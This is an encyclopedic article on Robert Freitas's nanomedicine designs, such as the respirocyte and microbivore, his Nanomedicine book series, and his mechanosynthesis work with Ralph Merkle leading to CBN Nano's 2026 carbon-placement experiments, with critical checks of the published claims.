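After his space research, Freitas worked in finance for a while. According to De Wolf's *Alcor Member Profile* (2022), Freitas published a newsletter with the results of a complex econometric model of the economy and various investments. Harvey Mudd College calls it a "value-forecasting model". In 2010 he also modelled the finances of Alcor, an Arizona organisation that preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

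"Once I realized what nanotechnology was, it just went click," he told de Wolf. Foresight Institute's *Interview of Nanomedicine author Robert Freitas* reports that he thought medicine would be the most important use of the technology because it could add years of healthy life, possibly soon enough for his own generation. He asked the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, whether anyone was working on this, and learned that nobody had written a systematic treatment or planned to. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Interview with Robert A. Freitas Jr. Part 1*, he has been writing one since 1994.

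Freitas became a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), which was then in Palo Alto. *Publications of Robert A. Freitas Jr* lists two internal design studies he wrote there in 1996, "Dermal zippers" and "The end of heart disease". IMM and Foresight sponsored his first book, and until 2021 Foresight hosted his Nanomedicine Page, a guide to the field with hundreds of links. Both organizations were close to Drexler, who gave IMM as his affiliation when he wrote the book's foreword. Merkle wrote the afterword.

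### The respirocyte

Freitas's first full design was the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell. He chose a fairly simple machine to show how much even a modest one could do. He did the analysis in 1995 and 1996, and *Nanotechnology Magazine* ran a popular version in October 1996. The full paper came out in 1998 in *Artificial Cells, Blood Substitutes, and Immobilization Biotechnology*, but its date causes confusion because his website says he "authored" the study in 1996. The website also calls it the first design study of a medical nanorobot in a peer-reviewed mainstream biomedical journal. De Wolf repeats this claim, but he is not an independent source because he worked with Freitas on a later book.

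*Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) starts with the simplest possible device, a tiny spherical tank of compressed oxygen. A flawless diamond tank could work at about 100,000 atmospheres, so filling it to 1,000 atmospheres leaves a hundredfold safety margin. But one cubic centimetre of tanks that only leaked oxygen would supply a body for just two minutes, and carbon dioxide would build up and make the blood acidic because the tanks wouldn't carry it away. The device therefore has to refill itself in the lungs and carry carbon dioxide back.

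Freitas borrowed Drexler's "sorting rotor" for the pumps. The rotor is a wheel about 14 nanometres across, with pockets around its rim that each fit one kind of molecule. A pocket facing the blood catches an oxygen molecule, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule into the tank. Turning the wheel the other way unloads the tank.

| Part | Freitas's design |
|---|---|
| Body | A diamond-like sphere 1 micrometre across, with 18 billion structural atoms |
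| Tanks | Up to 1.5 billion oxygen molecules, 1.5 billion of carbon dioxide and 6 billion of water |
| Pumps | Twelve stations around the equator, each able to fill or empty a tank in about 10 seconds |
| Power | An engine at each station that burns blood sugar with stored oxygen and yields 0.3 picowatts |
| Sensors | Gauges for gas concentrations, tank pressure, fuel and temperature |
| Control | Ten duplicate computers, each handling about 10,000 bits per second |
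| Commands | Pressure pulses that a doctor sends through the body |

The devices must be small enough to pass through capillaries, some of which are only 4 micrometres wide, but a much smaller sphere would use too much of its volume on walls. The water serves as ballast to adjust their density. To remove the devices, a doctor would run the patient's blood through a centrifuge and command them to match the density of the plasma, so that they stayed suspended while the blood cells separated out.

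### The 236-fold claim

The claim writers quote most often is that respirocytes deliver 236 times more oxygen to the tissues per unit volume than red cells do. Freitas (2000) puts it that way in *Respirocytes*, a text for an online gallery. The 2002 article gives nearly all the numbers needed to check it. A respirocyte holds 1.51 billion oxygen molecules in 0.52 cubic micrometres. A red cell has 270 million haemoglobin molecules, each of which binds four oxygen molecules, in a volume that textbooks put at about 90 cubic micrometres.

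Respirocyte: 1.51 × 10⁹ / 0.52 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹ molecules per cubic micrometre

Red cell: (2.7 × 10⁸ × 4) / 90 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷ molecules per cubic micrometre

The ratio is about 240, so the famous figure seems to compare the oxygen that each one stores. Red cells deliver only about a quarter of their capacity, because haemoglobin is about 95 per cent full when it leaves the lungs and still 70 per cent full when it returns. Freitas assumes that a respirocyte can deliver everything it stores. On those assumptions, the ratio for delivery is closer to 1,000. His proposed dose is consistent with this higher ratio. He matches the working capacity of all the red cells in a man's body, about 2.5 litres of them, with 5.36 trillion respirocytes, which take up less than 3 cubic centimetres.

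De Wolf writes that respirocytes carry 236 times as much oxygen as natural cells, but omits that this figure is per unit volume. One respirocyte is far smaller than a red cell and holds only 1.4 times as much oxygen.

Someone breathing normally at rest already has oxygen to spare, so respirocytes would mainly help in anaemia, lung disease, choking, drowning or extreme exertion. Freitas calculates that the largest safe dose, a litre of fluid containing 954 trillion devices, would let a person go without breathing for 3.8 hours at rest or 12 minutes while sprinting. The first figure is about right, because the devices would hold enough oxygen to fill about 54 litres at normal pressure, and a resting adult uses about a quarter of a litre a minute. But he also says the small dose would last nearly two minutes, and the same calculation gives only about one and a quarter.

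All of this depends on whether somebody can build the device, whether its tanks hold, and whether its rotors pick out the right molecules in real blood for years. Freitas wrote in 2001 that such machines might become possible in 10 to 30 years, but nobody has built one.

### What the books set out to do

Landes Bioscience published *Nanomedicine, Volume I: Basic Capabilities* (Freitas, 1999) in October 1999. It has 509 pages of small print, more than 3,700 references and over 270 equations, and Freitas estimated that it took him 19,000 hours. He mainly wanted to list parts that later designers could use, with the size, speed and power needs of each, rather than to design particular robots. The chapters cover how a device might sort molecules, sense its surroundings, change shape, get energy, communicate, navigate and move.

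He also redefined disease in his "volitional normative model", under which people are ill if their bodies do not work as they wish. Ageing then counts as a disease for anyone who does not want it, as does any other bodily limit a patient wants to remove.

In Volume I, Freitas examined whether heat from nanorobots would harm the body. Computers small enough to direct repairs inside cells would give off heat, and the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy had calculated that machines of Drexler's type might give off too much if they ran as fast as a desktop computer. Fahy reviewed the book in *A Gift From The Future* (Life Extension Magazine, 2000) and found Freitas's answer reassuring. A body can double its energy output with a temperature rise of only about 0.2 °C, and in hard exercise it can reach 16 times its resting output with a rise of a little over 3 °C. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts,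 so nanorobots could add another 100 with little effect. Freitas also described newer computer designs that might use one ten-thousandth as much energy as Drexler's original one.

This budget shows a weakness in the respirocyte's safety case. Freitas correctly says that if all 12 engines in a single device jammed on, its 7.3 picowatts would dissipate harmlessly into the surrounding water. But the device's ten duplicate computers would not protect against a software error they all shared. If such an error jammed on the engines in all 954 trillion devices in the largest dose, they would give off about 7 kilowatts, more than four times the heat of maximal exercise, until they had used up the sugar in the blood.

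Volume IIA, *Biocompatibility*, followed in October 2003, while Freitas was working at Zyvex. In it he examined how the body would react to nanorobots, either as trillions of separate particles or as whole artificial organs. He had already written about parts of the subject in Foresight's newsletter, with columns on whether nanorobots could cause cancer, how they might escape white blood cells, and how much room they could take up inside a cell.

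One problem he covered is whether blood proteins stick to diamond. Manufacturers already coat implants and stents with diamond-like carbon, which does not poison cells or cause clots, but proteins do stick to it. In *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones explains that this carbon is compatible with blood because the protein albumin coats it before fibrinogen can, which makes platelets less likely to attach. A stent can work with this coating, but a rotor probably cannot work if albumin fills its pockets. In a comment under the post, Freitas and Merkle agreed that nanorobots would need special coatings and pointed to Volume IIA for the research.

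### Reviews, prizes and missing volumes

Fahy's review was extremely favourable. He compared the book to Newton's *Principia* and doubted that an honest reader could remain deeply sceptical. But he also complained that some numbered references were missing and the rest were in no useful order, that many of the figures were poor, and that small slips showed Freitas was not a biologist. More seriously, he said, Freitas had written almost nothing about the energy needed for the chemical repairs themselves, as opposed to the energy for running the machines. Fahy later wrote the foreword to another of Freitas's books.

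He also endorsed an argument from Merkle's afterword that the logic of Drexler's *Nanosystems* was probably sound because nobody had found a significant flaw in it since 1992. Chemists and biologists may not have thought the book worth checking, so their silence is weak evidence that its logic is sound.

Writers outside this circle were more reserved. Health Forum Journal called Volume I "densely annotated, intricately reasoned". The German journalist Frank Schirrmacher, writing for the website Edge, called nanomedicine a science that "doesn't yet exist but is nevertheless described in great detail". Independent opinion on Volume IIA is harder to find. The reviewers on Freitas's own list include Merkle; Bradbury, who had scanned *Xenology*; and Chris Phoenix, who had written a paper with Freitas the year before.

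Freitas's website lists the 2005 Harold Ellis Award from the *International Journal of Surgery*, which published an invited editorial by him that December. Foresight's biography of Freitas confirms that he won the institute's 2007 Foresight Prize in Communication for explaining the benefits of advanced nanomedicine. The institute had also helped pay for the book.

Freitas has not finished the series. He first planned three volumes, then split the second in two. In *Nanomedicine Page*, he expected Volume IIB, *Systems and Operations*, in October 2006. In April 2007 he told the Lifeboat Foundation that he was still developing material for the last two books while also trying to work out how to build nanorobots. *Nanomedicine Book Site*, which he updated on 2 December 2025, still lists IIB and Volume III, *Applications*, as "in preparation". The published half of the series describes the robots'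 parts and the body's reaction to them. He planned to cover complete robots, their failures and side effects, and the treatment of particular diseases in the remaining two volumes.

### Later designs

Freitas published many of the robot designs separately. *Microbivores* (Freitas, 2005) describes an artificial white blood cell, which he first presented in a 2001 preprint. A doctor would inject the devices as an early treatment for septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood. Each would trap microbes, break them down internally and release the remains, a method Freitas calls "digest and discharge".

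The chromallocyte (2007) is more ambitious. It would enter a cell and replace the cell's chromosomes with new ones, which could correct inherited defects and accumulated damage at the same time. Freitas calls his 97-page paper on the design the first technical description of a cell repair nanorobot. Drexler had proposed such machines in general terms in 1986.

*Cryostasis Revival* (2022) began in September 2018, when de Wolf asked Freitas for a short paper on nanorobots that could work at very low temperatures. It had grown to 176 pages by January 2020, and the finished book has about 700. Freitas proposes reviving a frozen patient in three stages: collect information from the preserved body, compute how to repair it, then send in nanorobots to carry out the repairs. The first stage is crucial because the later ones cannot restore a person's memories if freezing or delay has destroyed the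 structures that hold them. Freitas covers people frozen after long delays or without protective chemicals, as well as those preserved under good conditions, and ends with 304 suggestions for research. Alcor, of which he has been a member since 2001, published the book and helped to fund it.

Other designs include artificial platelets, a machine to replace the entire bloodstream, and a 433-page plan for curing Alzheimer's disease. In September 2025 Freitas added a design for an implanted organ that would recycle the body's waste into food. He also moved away from medical journals, publishing the microbivore and chromallocyte papers in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists founded, and most of the recent designs as IMM reports. These designs have had less outside checking than the respirocyte, although they would require more advanced technology.

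### A change of meaning

Drexler and two co-authors used the word "nanomedicine" as a chapter title in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), and Freitas's Nanomedicine Page dates from 1998. His website quotes a passage from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that wrongly dates the term to the publication of Volume I in 1999. Freitas did a great deal to spread the term, but most researchers who use it now mean tiny particles that carry drugs or help with imaging.

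His definition left room for this, since it covered medicine at the molecular level using "engineered nanodevices and nanostructures", and a fatty bubble with a drug inside is an engineered nanostructure. American regulators approved Doxil, a cancer drug in particles of this kind, in 1995, and similar particles later carried the RNA in Covid-19 vaccines. Freitas had expected simpler materials to be useful first, with nanorobots to follow. Funding went to what researchers could already make, and "nanomedicine" came to refer to that work. By 2009 he was using a separate name for his own subject, in a chapter called "Medical Nanorobotics: The Long-Term Goal for Nanomedicine".

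### Would they work in the body?

Jones thinks the goal itself is mistaken. He supports nanomedicine, but expects it to produce better drug carriers that respond to their surroundings and perhaps carry out simple logic with molecules. In *Rupturing the nanotech rapture* (Jones, 2008), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he predicted that medical nanobots would be "more bio than bot". The magazine went further on its contents page, saying that nanorobots "violate the laws of physics", according to Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*. Jones did not claim that, and wrote on his blog that none of his objections proves nanorobots impossible.

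His case rests on conditions inside living tissue. Heat keeps every molecule in violent motion, water is as thick as syrup to something as small as a nanorobot, and surfaces stick together. Cells depend on these conditions, because their parts find each other by drifting, assemble themselves and work by changing shape. The same conditions would hinder Freitas's machines, which are designed like clockwork.

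Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, answered in nine points and called the problems "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Engineers can treat surfaces to control how proteins stick. The gears would run inside sealed housings, away from anything that might jam them. Diamond motors, unlike biological ones, do not need random heat motion to work. Experiments had shown that hard surfaces can slide over each other with almost no friction if their atoms do not line up.

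Jones replied to each point on his blog. The best coatings work much better in the laboratory than in the body, which soon clears drug particles that carry them. Diamond motors may not need heat motion, but it will still disturb them. Low friction depends on stiffness, but a diamond part a few nanometres across is fairly floppy.

Jones's best objection is that he had seen no convincing design for the openings that a nanorobot's sealed housing would need. A computer chip made in a clean room survives in a dusty office because only electrical signals pass in and out, but a medical nanorobot has to exchange molecules with the blood, so its openings must admit the right ones and keep everything else out. The respirocyte depends on such openings, with rotors that must handle oxygen, carbon dioxide, water and sugar in a fluid crowded with proteins. Freitas's calculations show that the volumes,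 pressures and energy roughly add up if the rotors work, but not that the rotors would work in blood.

Freitas and Merkle conceded much of this in their comment. They agreed that the field needed detailed designs, simulations and then experiments, and blamed the delay on a lack of money. By their estimate, Zyvex had spent about $900,000 on their kind of research between 1999 and 2005 and IMM no more than $100,000 in all, while the American government's nanotechnology programme was spending about $1 billion a year. Jones answered that funding tends to follow results. He pointed out that DNA nanotechnology had no national programme and no product close to market. For years it relied on the enthusiasm of one chemist, Ned Seeman, until able researchers began to join him in the late 1990s and their papers brought in grants. Freitas and Merkle, by their own account, were still among "a small handful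 of people" in their field.

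## Work with Ralph Merkle on building atom by atom, 2000 to 2026

Freitas had designed nanorobots that nobody knew how to build. From 2000 to 2004 he worked on this problem as a research scientist at Zyvex, a Texas company that aimed to develop molecular manufacturing. He began working there with Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s and later turned to nanotechnology. Their main subject was mechanosynthesis, the making of chemical bonds at chosen sites by mechanically positioning reactive molecules.

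Drexler had proposed in 1992 that machines could build diamond by mechanosynthesis, placing carbon atoms at chosen points. Industrial methods squeeze graphite or grow diamond from hot gas, and the carbon atoms land at random. A mechanosynthesis tool would place one or two carbon atoms at a time, then return with more. Merkle and Freitas set out to design the tip of such a tool in enough detail to calculate whether it would work.

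### The carbon-dimer tool

They presented their design at a Foresight conference in 2002 and published it in 2003. The tool carries a carbon dimer, two carbon atoms bonded together. Its reactive end, the tooltip, consists of fused cages of adamantane, a small molecule whose ten carbon atoms are arranged as in diamond. At two corners, an atom of silicon, germanium, tin or lead replaces a carbon atom, and the dimer forms a bridge between these two atoms.

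Freitas explains the intended reaction in his patent for Zyvex Labs, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*. Each carbon in the pair has a spare bond, which a temporary cap protects until the tool is in a vacuum. Once the cap is off, the operator presses the tip against bare diamond, and the pair bonds to carbon atoms in the surface. These bonds are stronger than the pair's bonds to the holder atoms, so when the operator pulls the tool back, the pair stays on the diamond. To reload the tool, the operator lets it pick up an acetylene molecule, which also contains two carbon atoms, and strips off the hydrogen.

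In the *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, kept by the Nanofactory Collaboration, the research network they founded, Freitas and Merkle call this the first complete tooltip proposed for placing carbon on diamond. The claim depends on the word "complete", because Drexler had already suggested tips for placing carbon pairs, and Merkle and Stephen Walch had calculated in 1998 how such a pair would attach to diamond.

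Merkle and Freitas checked the design with density functional theory, a standard method for estimating a molecule's energy from the distribution of its electrons. They concluded that the tool should be stable in a vacuum and able to hold the pair in position at room temperature. In later studies with colleagues, they found that a single pair stays in place on the diamond, but a second pair close to it can settle into 19 different arrangements, five of which are lasting defects.

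By 2006 the team had spent more than 100,000 hours of processor time on a model surface of 200 atoms, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*. In these simulations the germanium version of the tool worked at room temperature, but the silicon version worked only at about −193 °C. The tin version placed its carbon but came away distorted. To place an isolated pair of carbon atoms correctly, the germanium tool could miss by no more than 0.05 nanometres across the grooves of the surface and 0.1 nanometres along them, both less than the length of a carbon-carbon bond in diamond.

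A tooltip this small also needs a handle that a microscope can grip. In *How To Make a Nanodiamond* (2004), Freitas proposed putting the tooltip molecules upside down on a surface that diamond does not stick to well, growing a diamond crystal on each exposed base, and then breaking the crystals off with the tips attached. He filed a provisional patent application that February, and the US patent office granted the patent on 30 March 2010. He and Merkle call it the first patent for diamond mechanosynthesis. Freitas wrote in the patent that nobody had yet demonstrated diamond mechanosynthesis, but he pointed to an experiment on silicon at Osaka University, where researchers had pressed a microscope tip onto a single atom, pulled it out and pushed it back in without using any voltage.

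### Nine tools

Building diamond atom by atom takes more than one tool. Diamond surfaces usually have a coat of hydrogen, so a builder must remove hydrogen atoms and put them back, as well as add carbon, and must reload each tool after use. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) describes 65 reaction sequences for these tasks and nine tools that contain only carbon, hydrogen and germanium. In KurzweilAI's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*, Merkle said the tools were "simple enough, but flexible enough" to open up a huge range of possibilities.

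The set is meant to make diamond, sheets and tubes of graphene, and the nine tools themselves. Making its own tools would give the set closure at the molecular scale, the same test the NASA team had applied to its lunar factory. Freitas and Merkle spent three years on the calculations, again using density functional theory, and included the unwanted side reactions they thought plausible.

The 2008 paper is best read as a list of reactions worth trying. Freitas and Merkle could only check the side reactions they had thought of, and a favourable reaction energy is not enough to work out how to move the tool. Freitas later studied tool movement with Russian colleagues. In Foresight Institute's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool*, he describes their 2010 paper as the first extensive analysis of tool trajectories, but the paper covers the reloading of only one of the nine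 tools.

Foresight awarded Freitas its 2009 Feynman Prize for theory because he had proposed specific molecular tools and used quantum chemistry to test whether they could build complex structures. The citation also mentions his work on replicating systems and medical nanodevices. Like his 2007 prize, it came from an organisation that had supported his work.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought machines could not do chemistry this way. He published two objections in 2001 and debated them with Drexler in print in 2003. His "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves all the atoms around the site, so a machine would have to control many of them at once, and fingers made of atoms would not fit into the space. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom reactive enough to join the product would also stick to the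 finger carrying it.

According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary in a cryonics publication, Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His machines would position reactive groups already part of a larger molecule, and the geometry would favour one reaction over the others.

The carbon-dimer tool illustrates this reply. Chemists would make the molecule with the carbon pair already in it, so no finger has to grasp the pair. The crystal holds the neighbouring atoms still. The tool can be sticky as long as the pair binds more strongly to the surface than to the tool.

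Only experiments could show whether real atoms would behave this way. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006, found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such systems, and recommended experiments. Freitas and Merkle quote the review in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* as support for their programme. The review supports doing the experiments, but the committee took no position on whether they would succeed.

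### From a collaboration to a company

Sources date the start of the Nanofactory Collaboration to 2000, 2001 or 2006. Freitas and Merkle say they began it informally at Zyvex in autumn 2000, but according to a 2008 press release from the collaboration, they founded it in 2001. The 2006 date probably comes from the website, whose visitor counter starts on 14 June of that year.

The aim was a nanofactory, a proposed desktop-sized factory that would make large products by mechanosynthesis. By 2010 the network had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. They funded their work themselves or through their institutions, and some did not have a nanofactory in mind. Freitas and Merkle estimated that participants contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year until 2007.

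The sum rose to about $800,000 a year from 2008, mostly because a British research council funded Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had been discussing mechanosynthesis with Freitas since January 2005, and in October 2008 he began a five-year, $3 million programme to test some of the proposed reactions. The programme does not seem to have produced diamond. The Collaboration's bibliography includes papers as late as 2017 but still has "No entries" under experiments with diamond mechanosynthesis tools.

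In 2017 Canadian Bank Note Company, an Ottawa firm that prints banknotes and passports, acquired Nanofactory Corporation, which Freitas headed. The acquired company became CBN Nano Technologies. The new owner and the Canadian government paid for a large laboratory staff to work on mechanosynthesis full time, which the Collaboration had never had. CBN Nano Technologies' main papers have dozens of authors, including Freitas, Merkle and Damian Allis, a chemist who had worked on carbon-placing tools with both Freitas and Drexler.

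### Turning the microscope round

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that it can reveal single atoms. Researchers can also use the tip to move atoms, but they often do not know which atoms are at its end, and contact with the surface can rearrange them. This is a serious problem for mechanosynthesis, which needs a tool with a known structure. Moriarty's group studied the problem on silicon in 2012.

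In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues swapped the roles of probe and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C leaves a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across, where they build. Tool molecules are scattered on a flat piece of silicon opposite the probe. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe.

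Each tool is an adamantane cage with one germanium atom in it. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon, and a carbon pair with an iodine cap points upward. To carry out a reaction, the operators:

1. choose an upright tool and take an image of the building site with it
2. raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which exposes the reactive carbon
3. line the tool up with the target atom and set the voltage to zero
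4. bring the two sides together and pull them apart, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until something changes
5. move to a fresh tool and use it to inspect the result.

In their first demonstration, they pulled single hydrogen atoms off the probe at about 4 K (−269 °C), succeeding in 27 of 28 trials. Other groups had removed hydrogen from silicon long before, usually with electric current. This demonstration was new because a molecule of known structure removed the hydrogen by mechanical approach alone, and another molecule could be used to check the site afterwards.

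### Placing carbon and removing silicon

In May 2026 the company reported placing carbon pairs at chosen sites on silicon, the step that Merkle and Freitas had been designing tools for since 2002. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) worked on hydrogen-coated silicon at 4 K. They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. In their simulation of the next step, one end of the carbon pair bonds to the silicon as the tool approaches. As the tool withdraws, the pair's bond to germanium on the tool breaks, and the pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

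They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure that nobody had reported on silicon before. The table shows the steps for building two of these chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
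| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The last step is the hardest, probably because of crowding. The new carbon may attach to the adjacent finished chain, or the half-built chain may bond to its neighbour.

Cowie and colleagues identify the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. The match is close for the carbon pairs. For the four-carbon chains, the simulated image has a detail that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution. They have other evidence for the chains, including changes in the tool's own images when it loses its carbon.

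In the second 2026 paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues found that the same germanium tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. Aimed at the middle of a pair of silicon atoms, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They therefore made a version for removing silicon, replacing the germanium with a carbon atom so that the tool would hold its carbon pair more tightly. It removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

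The team attributes this improvement to the exchange of a single atom, but they also shortened the tool's legs, and the experiment does not fully separate the effects of the two changes. A run of 100 successes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Even so, the change from mixed to uniform results is striking. The team used the new tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it.

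Both 2026 papers credit Freitas with conceptualization and funding acquisition, but not with doing the experiments. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author works or has worked for the company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property.

### The old design and the new tool

The 2026 carbon-placing tool clearly descends from the one that Merkle and Freitas published in 2003, but it is simpler.

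| | Carbon-dimer tool, 2002–2004 | CBN's germanium tool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Fused adamantane cages | One adamantane cage |
| Holder | Two atoms, preferably germanium | One germanium atom |
| Carbon pair | Lies across the tip, with a bond at each end | Stands upright, with a bond at one end |
| Support | A diamond handle moves the tool | Three legs fix the tool to silicon, and the workpiece moves |
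| Target | Bare diamond | Silicon |
| Evidence | Simulations up to room temperature | Experiments at 4 K |

Fixing the tool in place removes the need for a diamond handle, the hardest part of Freitas's patented design to make. It also gives the operators thousands of identical tools to choose from, but each works only once. The experiments do not use the reloading reactions in the 2008 toolset. Chemists instead supply fresh tools by ordinary synthesis, much as the lunar factory would have received its "vitamin parts" from Earth.

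It has also become less clear why the tool releases the carbon. In the 2003 design, the carbon clearly bonds more strongly to the surface than to the tool. On silicon, Cowie and colleagues calculate 5.20 electronvolts for the bond to germanium and 5.14 for the bond to silicon, so the carbon should, if anything, stay on the tool. Yet it goes to the silicon 93 per cent of the time. Bond strengths alone evidently don't predict the result reliably. Diamond may be an easier target, since Blue and colleagues put a comparable carbon-carbon bond at 5.49 electronvolts.

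The experiments largely answer Smalley's objections as they apply to single reactions. Only nine of the 351 attempts in the May paper took a neighbouring hydrogen atom by mistake, so one tool can control a reaction without a finger for every atom nearby. The carbon pair also usually lets go. But both of his worries had some basis. On bare silicon the tool often stuck to the surface and tore out an atom, and the crowded fourth step failed about one time in six. Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems, at least in these systems. That seems right, although a cryonics publication has an obvious interest in the answer. Smalley also attacked the idea of a machine that could build almost anything, and a handful of reactions on one material cannot settle that.

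### How far off is a nanofactory?

No one has yet built a diamond part by mechanosynthesis. The longest carbon chain in these papers has four atoms, whereas diamond is a three-dimensional network in which each carbon bonds to four others. Freitas and Merkle list four capabilities that a nanofactory requires: diamond mechanosynthesis, automatic assembly of the finished parts, millions of production lines working in parallel, and software for designing the machines. The Canadian experiments, which use silicon, are a start on the first capability.

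A respirocyte has 18 billion atoms. A machine that placed them two at a time and never corrected a mistake would need a failure rate of about one in 13 billion placements to have an even chance of building a perfect device. The laboratory's current failure rate for placing a single pair is one in 15. At one placement a minute, the job would take 17,000 years. Error correction would allow a higher failure rate and parallel production would shorten the time, but so far the team has corrected errors by hand and works on one site at a time.

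Drexler and Allis had calculated in 2005 that a different carbon-placing tool, working on other carbon structures at room temperature, would fail to transfer its load only about once in 10²⁴ attempts. The comparison with the Canadian results is inexact but gives good reason to be careful with reliability figures based only on theory.

The web page *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006, since updated) lists three plans for getting from single reactions to a factory. Freitas and Merkle wrote the first, a research proposal for a complete development programme, in 2008. Freitas wrote the other two, on the equipment for a molecular workstation and on single-atom tips, in 2009 and 2010. Freitas and Merkle did not release any of the three until 2025. The Collaboration's website still suggests that complex medical nanorobots might become possible "perhaps by the 2020s", which now looks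 far too early.

Biostasis, citing conference abstracts, reports that the company is moving on to carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. A pair with hydrogen at only one end is asymmetric, so the operators will have to control which way it faces as well as where it lands. The commentary also lists independent replication among the open questions.
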